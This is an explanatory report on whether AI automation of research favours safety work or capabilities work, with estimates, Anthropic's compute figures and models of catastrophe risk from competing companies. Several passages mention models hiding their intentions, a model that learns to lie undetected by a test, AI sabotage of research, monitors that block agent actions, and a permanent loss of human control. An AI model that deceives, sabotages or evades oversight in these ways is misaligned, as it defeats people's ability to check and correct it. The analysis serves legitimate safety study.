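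A more efficient algorithm lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and the company can assign them to capabilities or safety research. A discovery about alignment usually doesn't enlarge the workforce in this way, so safety research gains from the feedback loop only to the extent that companies give it some of the new labor.

Safety research may have an advantage over capabilities research because its main problem could be largely solved. A method that kept ever stronger AI systems aligned would solve much of the safety problem for good, whereas capabilities researchers can go on improving algorithms almost indefinitely. Nobody knows whether such a method exists. If it doesn't, each generation of models may bring new safety problems, and the returns to safety research could diminish as fast as those to capabilities research.

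### Estimates of substitutability

Whitfill and Wu made the first empirical estimate of σ for frontier AI research. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They inferred σ from how the companies responded to changes in prices. As chips become cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labor with compute will shift strongly toward compute. If the ratio of compute to staff rises by 2 percent for each 1 percent rise in the price of labor relative to compute, σ is 2.

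With raw compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labor and compute strong substitutes. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labor would bring no progress unless the number of large experiments also rose.

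The results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell sharply while frontier models grew even faster, so a single experiment at frontier size became more expensive relative to wages. Meanwhile, companies shifted their spending from labor to compute. That shift looks like substitution of compute for labor if we use the price of a unit of compute, but like dependence on compute if we use the price of a frontier experiment.

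Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This holds constant the number of frontier-size experiments, which is the input the second estimate is about. The estimate for raw compute dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements, when they calculated compute prices differently.

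The record of algorithmic progress also makes a σ near zero hard to believe. Forethought argues that the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If those experiments were indispensable, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is strong evidence against a σ of zero but weaker evidence against 0.7, because the number of researchers grew over the same years and could have partly made up for the fall in experiments.

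How much research a fixed stock of chips can support depends heavily on whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. If researchers can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth the size, they can run a thousand times as many. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers already make some predictions from very small models and might learn to make better ones, but small experiments may become less informative as frontier models grow. Chan and colleagues conclude that progress in AI software could not keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips if experiments had to grow in proportion to frontier training runs.

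*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the attempt to measure substitutability inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu are among its co-authors, so this is partly an assessment of their own work. The paper mainly proposes measuring how research responds to small changes in each input, which doesn't require knowing the whole production function. It doesn't offer a better value of σ.

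One way to estimate these weights is to look at budgets. If a company spends its money as effectively as possible, an extra dollar brings the same progress whether it goes to staff or to chips. Each input's weight then equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which suggests a labor weight near 0.33, toward the lower end of Greenblatt's range. But budgets reflect only what companies believe about the effects of small changes in their inputs, so they can't show what would happen if labor rose tenfold.

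In the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. By a rough calculation, that would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, to raise research productivity by 15 percent. The gain so far has been about 9 percent at most, and that figure relies on a survey of Anthropic staff that probably overstates the benefit. They expect the gain per point to rise, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

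They also describe how a period of fast progress could end. If AI improves only one of two necessary steps in training, the compute cost of the other step limits how far the total cost can fall (Amdahl's law), and more labor of the same kind would not remove this bottleneck.

The most direct way to test how well labor and compute substitute for each other would be for a company to randomly assign different amounts of each to its research teams. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Safety teams could answer the same questions, which would help show whether labor has a higher weight in safety research.

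### What AI researchers expect

The people who run the experiments mostly expect compute to be the bottleneck. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that each employee suddenly had 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labor. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have enough additional compute to run the copies.

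The researchers guessed that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed that they were very uncertain. In the Cobb–Douglas formula with compute unchanged, that range implies a labor weight of about 0.10 to 0.44, which is lower than Greenblatt's 0.55. The comparison is rough because a 900-fold increase in labor is far beyond the range for which he trusts the formula, and because the 30 copies would partly duplicate each other's work.

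Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments already wait in a backlog for compute, so extra labor would not bring enormous gains. They saw more room for improvement in small experiments, where writing the code is often the slowest part, than in large ones, which researchers have usually already debugged at a smaller scale.

They disagreed about how much more progress better thinking could produce with the same chips. One argued that people are already good at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone can become. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so AI might help by picking more of those. AI systems doing research could also read the entire literature, stop runs early when they are failing, and catch experiments that rest on a confused question. Compute would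 hardly limit some kinds of work, such as fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular task, and searching for better prompts, because they use so little of it.

The interviews took place in March 2024 with people from the interviewers' professional networks, who probably expected faster progress than most AI researchers did. Part of what the interviewees disagreed about has since become testable.

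*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose and interpret experiments. The researchers created eight tasks in which the model under test proposed experiments and drew conclusions. To separate this thinking from programming, they had the same AI programmer carry out the experiments for every participant. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip common in AI research. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

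The experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach a comparable score (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For leading models, this factor has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

In the production function, such skill acts like additional compute. A company that chooses its experiments 2.3 times as well gets as much from its chips as if they were 2.3 times faster, which raises the limit that fixed compute puts on its progress. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, and every experiment had to fit on one chip. Their finding may not carry over to frontier-scale experiments, where compute should limit progress the most.

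### Does safety research need less compute?

Automation could favor safety research if that research is less compute-intensive than capabilities research, because labor would then have a higher weight in it and the same increase in labor would speed it up more. Supporters of this view point out that safety research today seems to be short of researchers more than of chips. They add that theory alone could in principle solve a large part of the alignment problem, while purely theoretical capabilities research is harder to imagine. Even if a company kept spending the same share of its resources on alignment, say 5 percent, its alignment workforce would grow along with its AI labor.

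The premise holds best for theory. Defining what it means for an AI system to be honest, or proving that a training method has a certain property, takes almost no experiment compute. However, AI systems that do theory need inference compute, and the chips that run them could instead run experiments or serve customers. The compute they use is no longer negligible. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. Theory also has to apply to real systems, and checking whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a particular model usually takes experiments on that model.

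Work on frontier models needs much more compute. In the Forethought interviews, which were about capabilities, one researcher gave an example that also bears on safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. Researchers who had only small models might have given up on the method, which later became a standard way to make models follow instructions.

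In some cases, scale may matter more for safety research than for capabilities research. Researchers who want to train models more efficiently can often measure a small improvement in a small model and extrapolate. But studying whether a model hides its intentions requires a model that is able to hide them, and a small one may not be. Safety researchers can often use a model that the company has already trained, though, and running a model takes far less compute than training it. Some practical alignment work also needs very little hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks include making models resist malicious prompts, with the same limit of 40 hours on one chip.

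*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* instead uses an economic model in which safety research runs on compute, just as capabilities research does, and abundant labor gives it no special advantage. It estimates that if a company put all its compute into safety, the danger from an AI model of a given ability would halve about every 2.9 months. This figure comes from fitting the economic model to the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The paper notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe.

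The labor weight of safety research therefore depends on how much of it needs experiment compute. In the simple formula for σ = 0.5, the field's weight is the average of the weights for each kind of work, in proportion to their shares. If 70 percent of safety work needed no experiment compute and the other 30 percent had a labor weight of 0.5, the weight for the whole field would be 0.85. With the proportions reversed, it would be 0.65. These averages assume that safety needs both kinds of work. If theory alone could solve the problem, a shortage of compute for the rest would matter much less.

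### An illustrative example

The following numbers are invented to show how the argument works, and are not estimates. AI raises research labor tenfold in both fields and is equally useful in each. Labor's weight is 0.5 in capabilities research and 0.85 in safety research, and σ is 0.5. If compute stays the same, the speed-up factors are:

Capabilities: 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 1.8

Safety: 1 / (0.85/10 + 0.15/1) = 4.3

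Safety research speeds up far more than capabilities research, and its relative pace is 2.3. Even unlimited labor could speed up capabilities research by a factor of at most 2 and safety research by at most 6.7.

Now suppose that the company also quadruples the compute for capabilities research and gives safety none of the increase:

Capabilities: 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/4) = 5.7

Capabilities research is now ahead, and the relative pace of safety falls to 0.74. Abundant labor had left compute as the scarce input, so additional compute greatly helped capabilities research, which depends on it more. Increasing compute by a factor of 2.7 would have been enough to cancel safety's lead. Such an increase could happen quickly, since a company's total compute quadruples in a year in the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings*.

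The result changes with σ, as the table shows for the same weights and the same increases.

| σ | Capabilities, same compute | Safety, same compute | Capabilities, four times the compute | Relative pace of safety after the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 0.74 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 0.95 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 1.06 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 1.12 |
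| 2.58 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 1.22 |

The order reverses at a σ of about 0.73, which is close to the estimate for US manufacturing and well within the range consistent with Whitfill and Wu's results. At a higher σ, labor can replace compute more easily, so having a fixed amount of compute slows safety research less.

The weights matter as well. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for capabilities, the Cobb–Douglas formula gives a speed-up of 10^0.55 · 4^0.45 = 6.6 for capabilities and 10^0.85 = 7.1 for safety, so safety stays slightly ahead. But at 0.7, the top of Greenblatt's range, capabilities research reaches 7.6 and overtakes safety. If safety's own weight is only 0.65, its speed-up drops to 4.5, and safety falls behind throughout Greenblatt's range for capabilities.

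Better choice of experiments would also narrow safety's relative lead, because capabilities research is more compute-intensive. If AI made every unit of compute 2.3 times as productive in both fields, as in the best *TasteVal* result, the original factor would rise from 1.8 to 3.7 for capabilities and from 4.3 to 6.7 for safety.

All of these reversals depend on the company giving new compute only to capabilities research. If safety research also received four times as much compute, then with σ at 0.5 it would speed up 8.2 times, compared with 5.7 times for capabilities.

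## How AI companies divide compute between capabilities and safety

Once AI does the research, even safety work that involves no experiments has to compete for compute, because the AI researchers doing it run on chips that the company could use for other work.

Companies can easily move chips from one use to another. Gan notes in his paper on compute allocation that Anthropic, in the registration statement for its share sale, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says demand has historically exceeded supply. More compute for safety therefore means less for customers or for capabilities research. In the invented two-field example, the company's choice of who got the new chips was enough to decide which field sped up more.

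Automation also makes chips more valuable to researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to increase their compute in proportion, because they need it to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's Cobb–Douglas formula, where labor has a weight of 0.55, ten times the labor means each additional chip adds about 3.5 times as much progress. Automation makes chips more valuable for safety research too, so how a company divides new chips depends on what it expects to gain from each field.

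### Anthropic's figures for one week

Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and July 20, 2026. It published this figure in September, along with its estimate of how much research Claude leads. One reason Anthropic gives for tracking compute is that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

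The 6 percent figure is a deliberately low estimate. According to IT之家, Anthropic's count of safety research excluded work that also improves capabilities. It also excluded the compute used to run its safety classifiers, which are models that check for misuse.

Press accounts disagree about what another figure from the same week, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute within AI-driven research. IT之家's version is more likely to be right. It reports that Anthropic called both figures conservative because mixed-purpose work did not count as safety. That explanation makes sense only if both figures measure safety's share.

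If so, safety's share of compute was twice as high in AI-driven research as in research overall, so AI-driven work made up about 2.1 times as large a share of safety's compute as of capabilities' compute. This fits the prediction that cheap AI labor suits safety research, but the evidence is weak because capabilities teams need much of their compute for large training runs. That would produce the same pattern even if they used AI researchers as much as safety teams did. If EconoTimes is right instead, the 12 percent figure provides no information about safety.

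Anthropic also cautions that safety research needs less compute, so its share of compute does not directly measure the effort that goes into it. This is reasonable while people do most of the work, since a field with 6 percent of the compute could have a much larger share of the staff. The caveat weakens as AI does more of the research, because a small share of compute then also means a small share of the labor.

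The start or end of one large training run could also change a single week's percentages considerably. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could produce these figures regularly. The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and which data it used, and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs. Any job that helped capabilities at all would count as capabilities work, even if it also helped safety. An outside auditor would check the result. Dean and Larsen argue that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute,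 the possible error is at least as large as the safety share that Anthropic reported.

### Pledges and other disclosures

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. That amount would be a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute as the total grew. If the total doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be 10 percent of the total after one year and about 1 percent after four.

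OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for this research in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the share it had publicly promised.

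According to Gan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Hiring safety staff would count toward this target because it covers money rather than just compute, but hiring alone could hardly close the gap at a company like Anthropic. Suppose salaries make up a third of research costs and compute makes up the rest. If safety gets 6 percent of the compute, that amounts to 4 percent of the budget, and safety would need about 88 percent of the salaries to reach a third of the total. Even if safety's true share of compute were 12 percent, it would need about 76 percent.

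Other figures divide compute between research and customers without separating safety from capabilities. Gan has collected several of them:

| Company and period | Share of compute spending |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about three quarters on research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half on research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60 percent on research and development |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73 percent on everything except paying customers |

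Anthropic's 73 percent includes compute for free users and for the company's internal use of its models. If all of it went to research, the 6 percent of research compute used for safety would be about 4 percent of the company's total compute.

### Revenue, rivalry and the demand for safety

AI companies earn revenue immediately from compute that serves customers, and later from compute used to develop better models, which attract more customers. Compute used for safety research often does not earn money in either way. Competition also discourages companies from moving chips from capabilities to safety, because a company that does so may lose its lead and the revenue it needs to buy more chips.

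Several AI companies plan to have AI do much of the alignment research for stronger systems. Critics doubt that the companies would give this work enough compute. They point out that the companies already assign most of their many capable human researchers to capabilities, and could easily divide their AI researchers the same way. One reply is that companies will change their priorities once their systems become nearly dangerous. But the leading company will probably still have a rival a few months behind, so it will have the same reason not to slow down.

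Companies' present behavior is the best available evidence about this, and both it and the fate of OpenAI's pledge mostly support the critics. The 12 percent figure, if it does measure safety's share of AI-driven research, suggests that safety might get a somewhat larger share of automated researchers than of other compute, though 88 percent would still go to other work.

AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for some safety work. A customer will not give an AI agent access to its files if the agent might delete or leak them, and the AI company faces similar risks when agents work on its own systems. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026 and found that a real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002 percent of the actions. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human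 reviewers. The need for such monitoring grows as people and companies use more agents.

This demand probably favors safety work on problems that customers notice. If a model ignores instructions, customers complain or leave. But the company may lose no sales today if a model hides its intentions, or if a training method will fail only on much stronger systems. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would also fall on people outside the company.

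### Gan's model of a single company

Gan models how a company should divide its compute during a takeoff, in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing the best human experts in every field. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months. The company uses 50 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, at this pace:

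dF/dt = B(F) · √(xK)

K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capabilities research. B(F) is the productivity of that research, which rises tenfold by the end of the period because better models do better research. The equation has no separate term for labor, which suits a company whose researchers are mostly AI systems.

Because of the square root, a company that halves x slows its progress to about 71 percent of the old pace at any given capability and date. The delay is smaller than this slowdown suggests, because the company has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages. The square root of its compute doubles every 12 months, so work that would have taken 18 months requires 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units of research effort, in suitable units. At 71 percent of the pace, the same work takes T months, where 2^(T/12) − 1 = 1.83/0.71.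 This gives T = 22.1, so halving the compute for capabilities research delays the company by only about four months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers all later danger:

dS/dt = 0.086 · [½ + ½ · √(s/5%)]

Here s is safety's share of compute and time is in months. The model multiplies both the monthly danger and the danger of each step forward by e^(−S). At a 5 percent share, safety research halves the danger about every eight months. Half of this progress comes from studying models already in use, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so doubling the share to 10 percent speeds up safety research by only about a fifth. Even with all the company's compute, it would go only 2.7 times as fast as at 5 percent.

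The danger over the 18 months adds up to about 1.39. In the model, a catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and its probability is 1 − e^(−1.39), or 75 percent.

Much of the model's result on whether automation favors capabilities or safety comes from the assumptions in these equations. At full speed, capabilities research becomes about 28 times faster over the period as models improve and compute grows, while safety research keeps the same monthly pace. The relative pace of safety research therefore falls sharply in the main version, though Gan also tries versions in which safety research becomes more productive as AI improves.

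### Who should pay for extra safety compute

An AI company can get more compute for safety research by taking it from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers gives them less service but doesn't delay new capabilities. If the company takes it from capabilities research instead, customers keep their share, but every later capability arrives later. That delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before AI reaches each new level of danger, though people also live with each level for longer.

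Gan measures how much both choices reduce the services customers receive. In the main scenario, customers can lose about 2.1 months' worth of the services they would normally get during the takeoff period. No capability can be delayed by more than 12 months, since a rival might otherwise catch up. The table shows how much different policies reduce the probability of catastrophe under these limits.

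| Policy | Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5 percent | 75 percent |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 14.8 percent | 58 percent |
| Customers pay, most of the safety work early | over a third at first, falling to 5 percent | 51 percent |

Using compute for safety early works better partly because three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months, so early discoveries can reduce almost all of it. Customers also lose less when the company takes compute from them early, because the models are weaker then and less useful to them. Under the best policy that takes compute only from customers, safety's share is back to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway along its scale, around month 15.

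The case for giving safety more compute early, relative to customers, weakens if AI greatly improves safety research during the takeoff period, since a company could then learn more by waiting. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over that period to reverse the advice, and even that might not be enough.

Whether capabilities research should also give up compute depends largely on what happens to its compute once the takeoff period ends. Taking a given amount of compute from capabilities research reduces danger 25 percent more than taking it from customers. But each percentage point taken from research also delays the end of the period by about three days, and customers lose whatever they would have gained in those days. That loss would be large if customers could use all the compute that capabilities research no longer needs, because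 their share would then jump to 95 percent, and much smaller if they could use none of it.

With Gan's other central assumptions unchanged, capabilities research is the cheaper source of extra safety compute in any of these cases:

- Customers could use less than 63.5 percent of the company's compute after the takeoff period.
- Safety needs so much compute that customers would lose more than about 30 percent of their normal services during the period.
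- Capabilities research starts with more than 64 percent of the compute, so a small cut barely slows it.
- The pace of capabilities research responds only weakly to compute, with an exponent below 0.31 instead of the 0.5 in the square root.
- About nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, so safety gains more from time than from chips.

If safety research were less than about a seventh as productive as Gan assumes, customers should pay even if they couldn't use any additional compute later. Delay would then expose people to danger for longer, and safety researchers wouldn't learn enough in that time to make up for it.

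The best source of extra safety compute for a real company may change from one year to the next. Anthropic spent at least 62 percent of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers in 2025, and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026. If all of this was capabilities research, the company went from just below Gan's 64 percent threshold to well above it, and extra safety compute should now come from capabilities research. The true share for capabilities research is lower, because the totals include free users and some safety work. OpenAI's estimated shares for 2024 and 2025 also fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

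### A scenario and not a forecast

The fall from 75 to 51 percent follows from untested assumptions. Gan took the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, whose members estimated it by judgment. The same example includes a guess that strict limits on risk would reduce the probability to 40 percent. Gan represented those limits as a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research so that the model would reproduce the 40 percent. The high productivity of safety research in the model therefore comes from that guess.

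If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the same kind of policy lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases, the total danger over the period falls by about half. The starting probability is an input to the model, which calculates the reduction. That reduction depends on assumptions that favor safety work, for example that safety findings stay useful for much stronger AI models and that the danger ends when the takeoff period does.

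The model also assumes that a regulator can see how a company uses its compute and enforce the rules. In the main version, safety research does not advance capabilities. Gan tested what would happen if a regulator had to commit to fixed shares of compute without knowing how safety research works. In ten versions where safety research did not advance capabilities, not knowing this raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points at the main budget. When safety research might advance capabilities, not knowing raised it by up to 5.9 points if customers could use all the compute freed after takeoff. The difficulty of separating safety research from capabilities research is therefore a practical problem for anyone who wants to set compute shares.

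### Competing companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same takeoff model to three companies competing for a commercial prize. Each company chooses how much compute to put into capabilities research, while safety's share stays fixed. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the prize for all three.

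In the model, the competing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months. If they followed a common rule that maximized their joint gains, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 4.1 percent. The rule would come close to halting capabilities research, because by the model's formula for arrival dates, taking 69 months means giving that research less than 0.1 percent of compute and relying on the growth of compute to make up the difference.

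Companies race in this model partly because each ignores the danger it creates for the others, and partly because each wants to win the prize. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the total danger by about 0.083. Impatience and indifference to the other companies' losses would justify passing up a reduction of only about 0.0075, so Gan attributes the rest to competition for the prize. However, he set the strength of that competition so that racing companies would choose to spend half their compute on capabilities research. The result therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but doesn't measure how strong it is.

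Removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the companies already take full account of the danger they pose to each other closes less of the gap, and the average over the two orders is 65 percent. That average falls to 44 percent when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent.

When there are more competitors, each company puts a larger share of its compute into capabilities. Sharing every capabilities finding immediately would have the opposite effect, because no company could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can also use what they publish.

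A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down less than it does. Gan expects the same weakness in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each company still gains as much from going faster as it would without the accord.

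Giving safety more compute does not replace a limit on speed in this model either. If every competing company had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, five times the original share, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, still far above the 4.1 percent under the common rule. This difference depends heavily on the assumption that better AI speeds up capabilities research but not safety research. If AI also made safety research much faster, the same compute would provide more protection, and companies would have less need to slow down.

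## Why research with measurable goals is automated first

Even if a company gave safety research as much compute as capabilities research, AI might speed up capabilities research more, because capabilities research usually gets better feedback. Someone trying to make a training program run faster can check each change by timing the program, but there is no equally good test of whether a model would stay honest once it was powerful enough to get away with lying.

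### Training on scores and working toward scores

Good feedback helps developers make AI better at research. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. Developers can train a model this way on any task they can score, so models tend to improve fastest at those tasks.

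Feedback also helps once the trained model is doing research. An agent can change something, run an experiment, look at the score and try again, without knowing in advance which of its ideas are good. Joe Carlsmith gives both of these reasons why work that people can evaluate is easier to automate, in a discussion of automated alignment research in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

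Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs won't become 52 times faster, but the test is a fair way to compare models.

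People who work with AI on such tasks also benefit from better models. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

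A score also helps agents recover when they get stuck. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often got stuck at quite different scores, even with much more compute. He therefore splits a run into several copies that keep all the files but start with an empty chat. After a fixed period, the agent continues from the copy with the highest score. On 13 research and engineering tasks, this raised the average score by 66 percent compared with a single run, and by 44 percent compared with the best of several independent runs, for the same compute. The method needs a reliable score to choose which copy to continue from.

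### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" research, a clear measurement shows whether the work succeeded. In "normal science", researchers have to interpret their results, but they can test an interpretation with more experiments. In conceptual research, they can evaluate an idea only by thinking and arguing about it.

| Kind of research | Example from capabilities | Example from safety |
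|---|---|---|
| Number go up | Making a model better at predicting text | Making a model cheat less often on its tasks |
| Normal science | Finding out why a training method helps small models but not large ones | Finding out how a model represents a concept internally |
| Conceptual research | Drawing up an overall plan for building human-level AI | Deciding what evidence would show that a model is safe |

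Both branches do all three kinds of research, but capabilities researchers have many more good metrics. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science, about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics, and is fairly optimistic that AI can do it. He worries more about conceptual work. People still disagree about basic questions in philosophy and about the long-term future, so human judgment is a weak check on an AI's answers to such questions. Some questions become testable over time. For example, models that hide their goals were once a purely theoretical concern, but researchers can now test some of the theories about them in experiments.

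Carlsmith suggests using automated experimental research to find better ways to evaluate conceptual research. For example, AI researchers could test whether people judge an argument more accurately after watching two AI systems debate it. Such tests are most informative when the experimenters know the right answer, but they usually don't know it for conceptual questions.

Companies also have commercial reasons to find better ways to evaluate work that is hard to score, because they want AI to do other work of this kind, such as business strategy and product design. The methods they develop could carry over to alignment. But Carlsmith warns that these methods may come too late, after AI has sped up capabilities research.

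### Choosing what to measure

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides alignment work differently. Empirical research means designing and running experiments toward a given aim. Conceptual research means working out what the aim should be and how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making particular AI systems more aligned, for instance by checking their training data for examples that would teach them bad behavior.

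Cotton-Barratt counts the design of metrics and benchmarks as conceptual work. Today the same people often design the metrics and run the experiments, and the design is often the harder part. But AI could take over nearly all the experiments while people still have to decide what to measure. Agents have already done alignment research by themselves when people gave them a score to improve.

Empirical alignment research takes mostly the same skills as capabilities research, so Cotton-Barratt expects that AI able to do one will be able to do much of the other. Both fields might then speed up together, as long as the alignment metrics are good. If the metrics are poor, faster research could do harm. Suppose developers train a model until a test no longer detects it lying. The model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at lying in ways the test doesn't detect. Cotton-Barratt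 thinks that developers who optimize for the best available alignment metrics could end up with a less aligned system than developers who follow their best guess about how to train an aligned one.

David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, lists five properties that determine how soon AI can automate a research task:

- how cheaply people can check the output
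- how well specified the task is
- how fast the feedback arrives
- how much training data exists for that kind of work
- how many fields the task draws on.

He expects AI to automate well-specified technical work first, then open-ended work within one field, and finally formalization and strategic judgment. Formalization means turning a vague concern into a precise question, such as defining deceptive alignment (when a model only pretends to share its developers' goals) precisely enough to design a valid test for it. He thinks most of his team's research still needs this step, because the team reports that it has not found the right precise questions for three of its five research agendas.

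In March 2026 he predicted that AI would do nearly all the well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. He expected it to make formalization only about twice as fast, with no large jump for 18 months, though he admits there is little data on formalization. He also expected well-defined mathematical work to lag 6 to 12 months behind experimental work on AI. That estimate looks too cautious after the AI proofs of autumn 2026, but the proofs do fit his list of properties, because a computer can easily check a proof.

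If AI only doubles the speed of formalization, and formalization makes up much of safety research, this would severely limit how much AI can speed up safety research. As a hypothetical example, say formalization takes up 30 percent of the work in safety research and 10 percent in capabilities research, and AI does everything else instantly. Safety research then becomes 1 / (0.3/2) = 6.7 times faster and capabilities research 1 / (0.1/2) = 20 times faster, so the pace of safety research relative to capabilities research falls to a third of what it was. This happens even though AI speeds up each kind of task equally in both fields.

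### Wehner's forecast

Jan Wehner has tried to predict which areas of AI research will be the first to progress ten times as fast as today. He scored five areas of capabilities research and five of safety research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means that AI can speed up the area more easily. The overall score is an average of the seven, weighted as follows: feedback quality (2.5), freedom from compute limits (2.5), reliance on routine engineering instead of new insight (1.5), short tasks (1), the commercial incentive to automate (0.5), a low risk of sabotage by the AI itself (0.4) and the amount of data available for training (0.2).

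| Research area | Branch | Feedback quality | Freedom from compute limits | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) | Capabilities | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Efficiency of training and inference | Capabilities | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Data generation and selection | Capabilities | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Post-training (training after a model has learned to predict text) | Capabilities | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
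| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned system could do) | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Pretraining algorithms (how a model learns to predict text) | Capabilities | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
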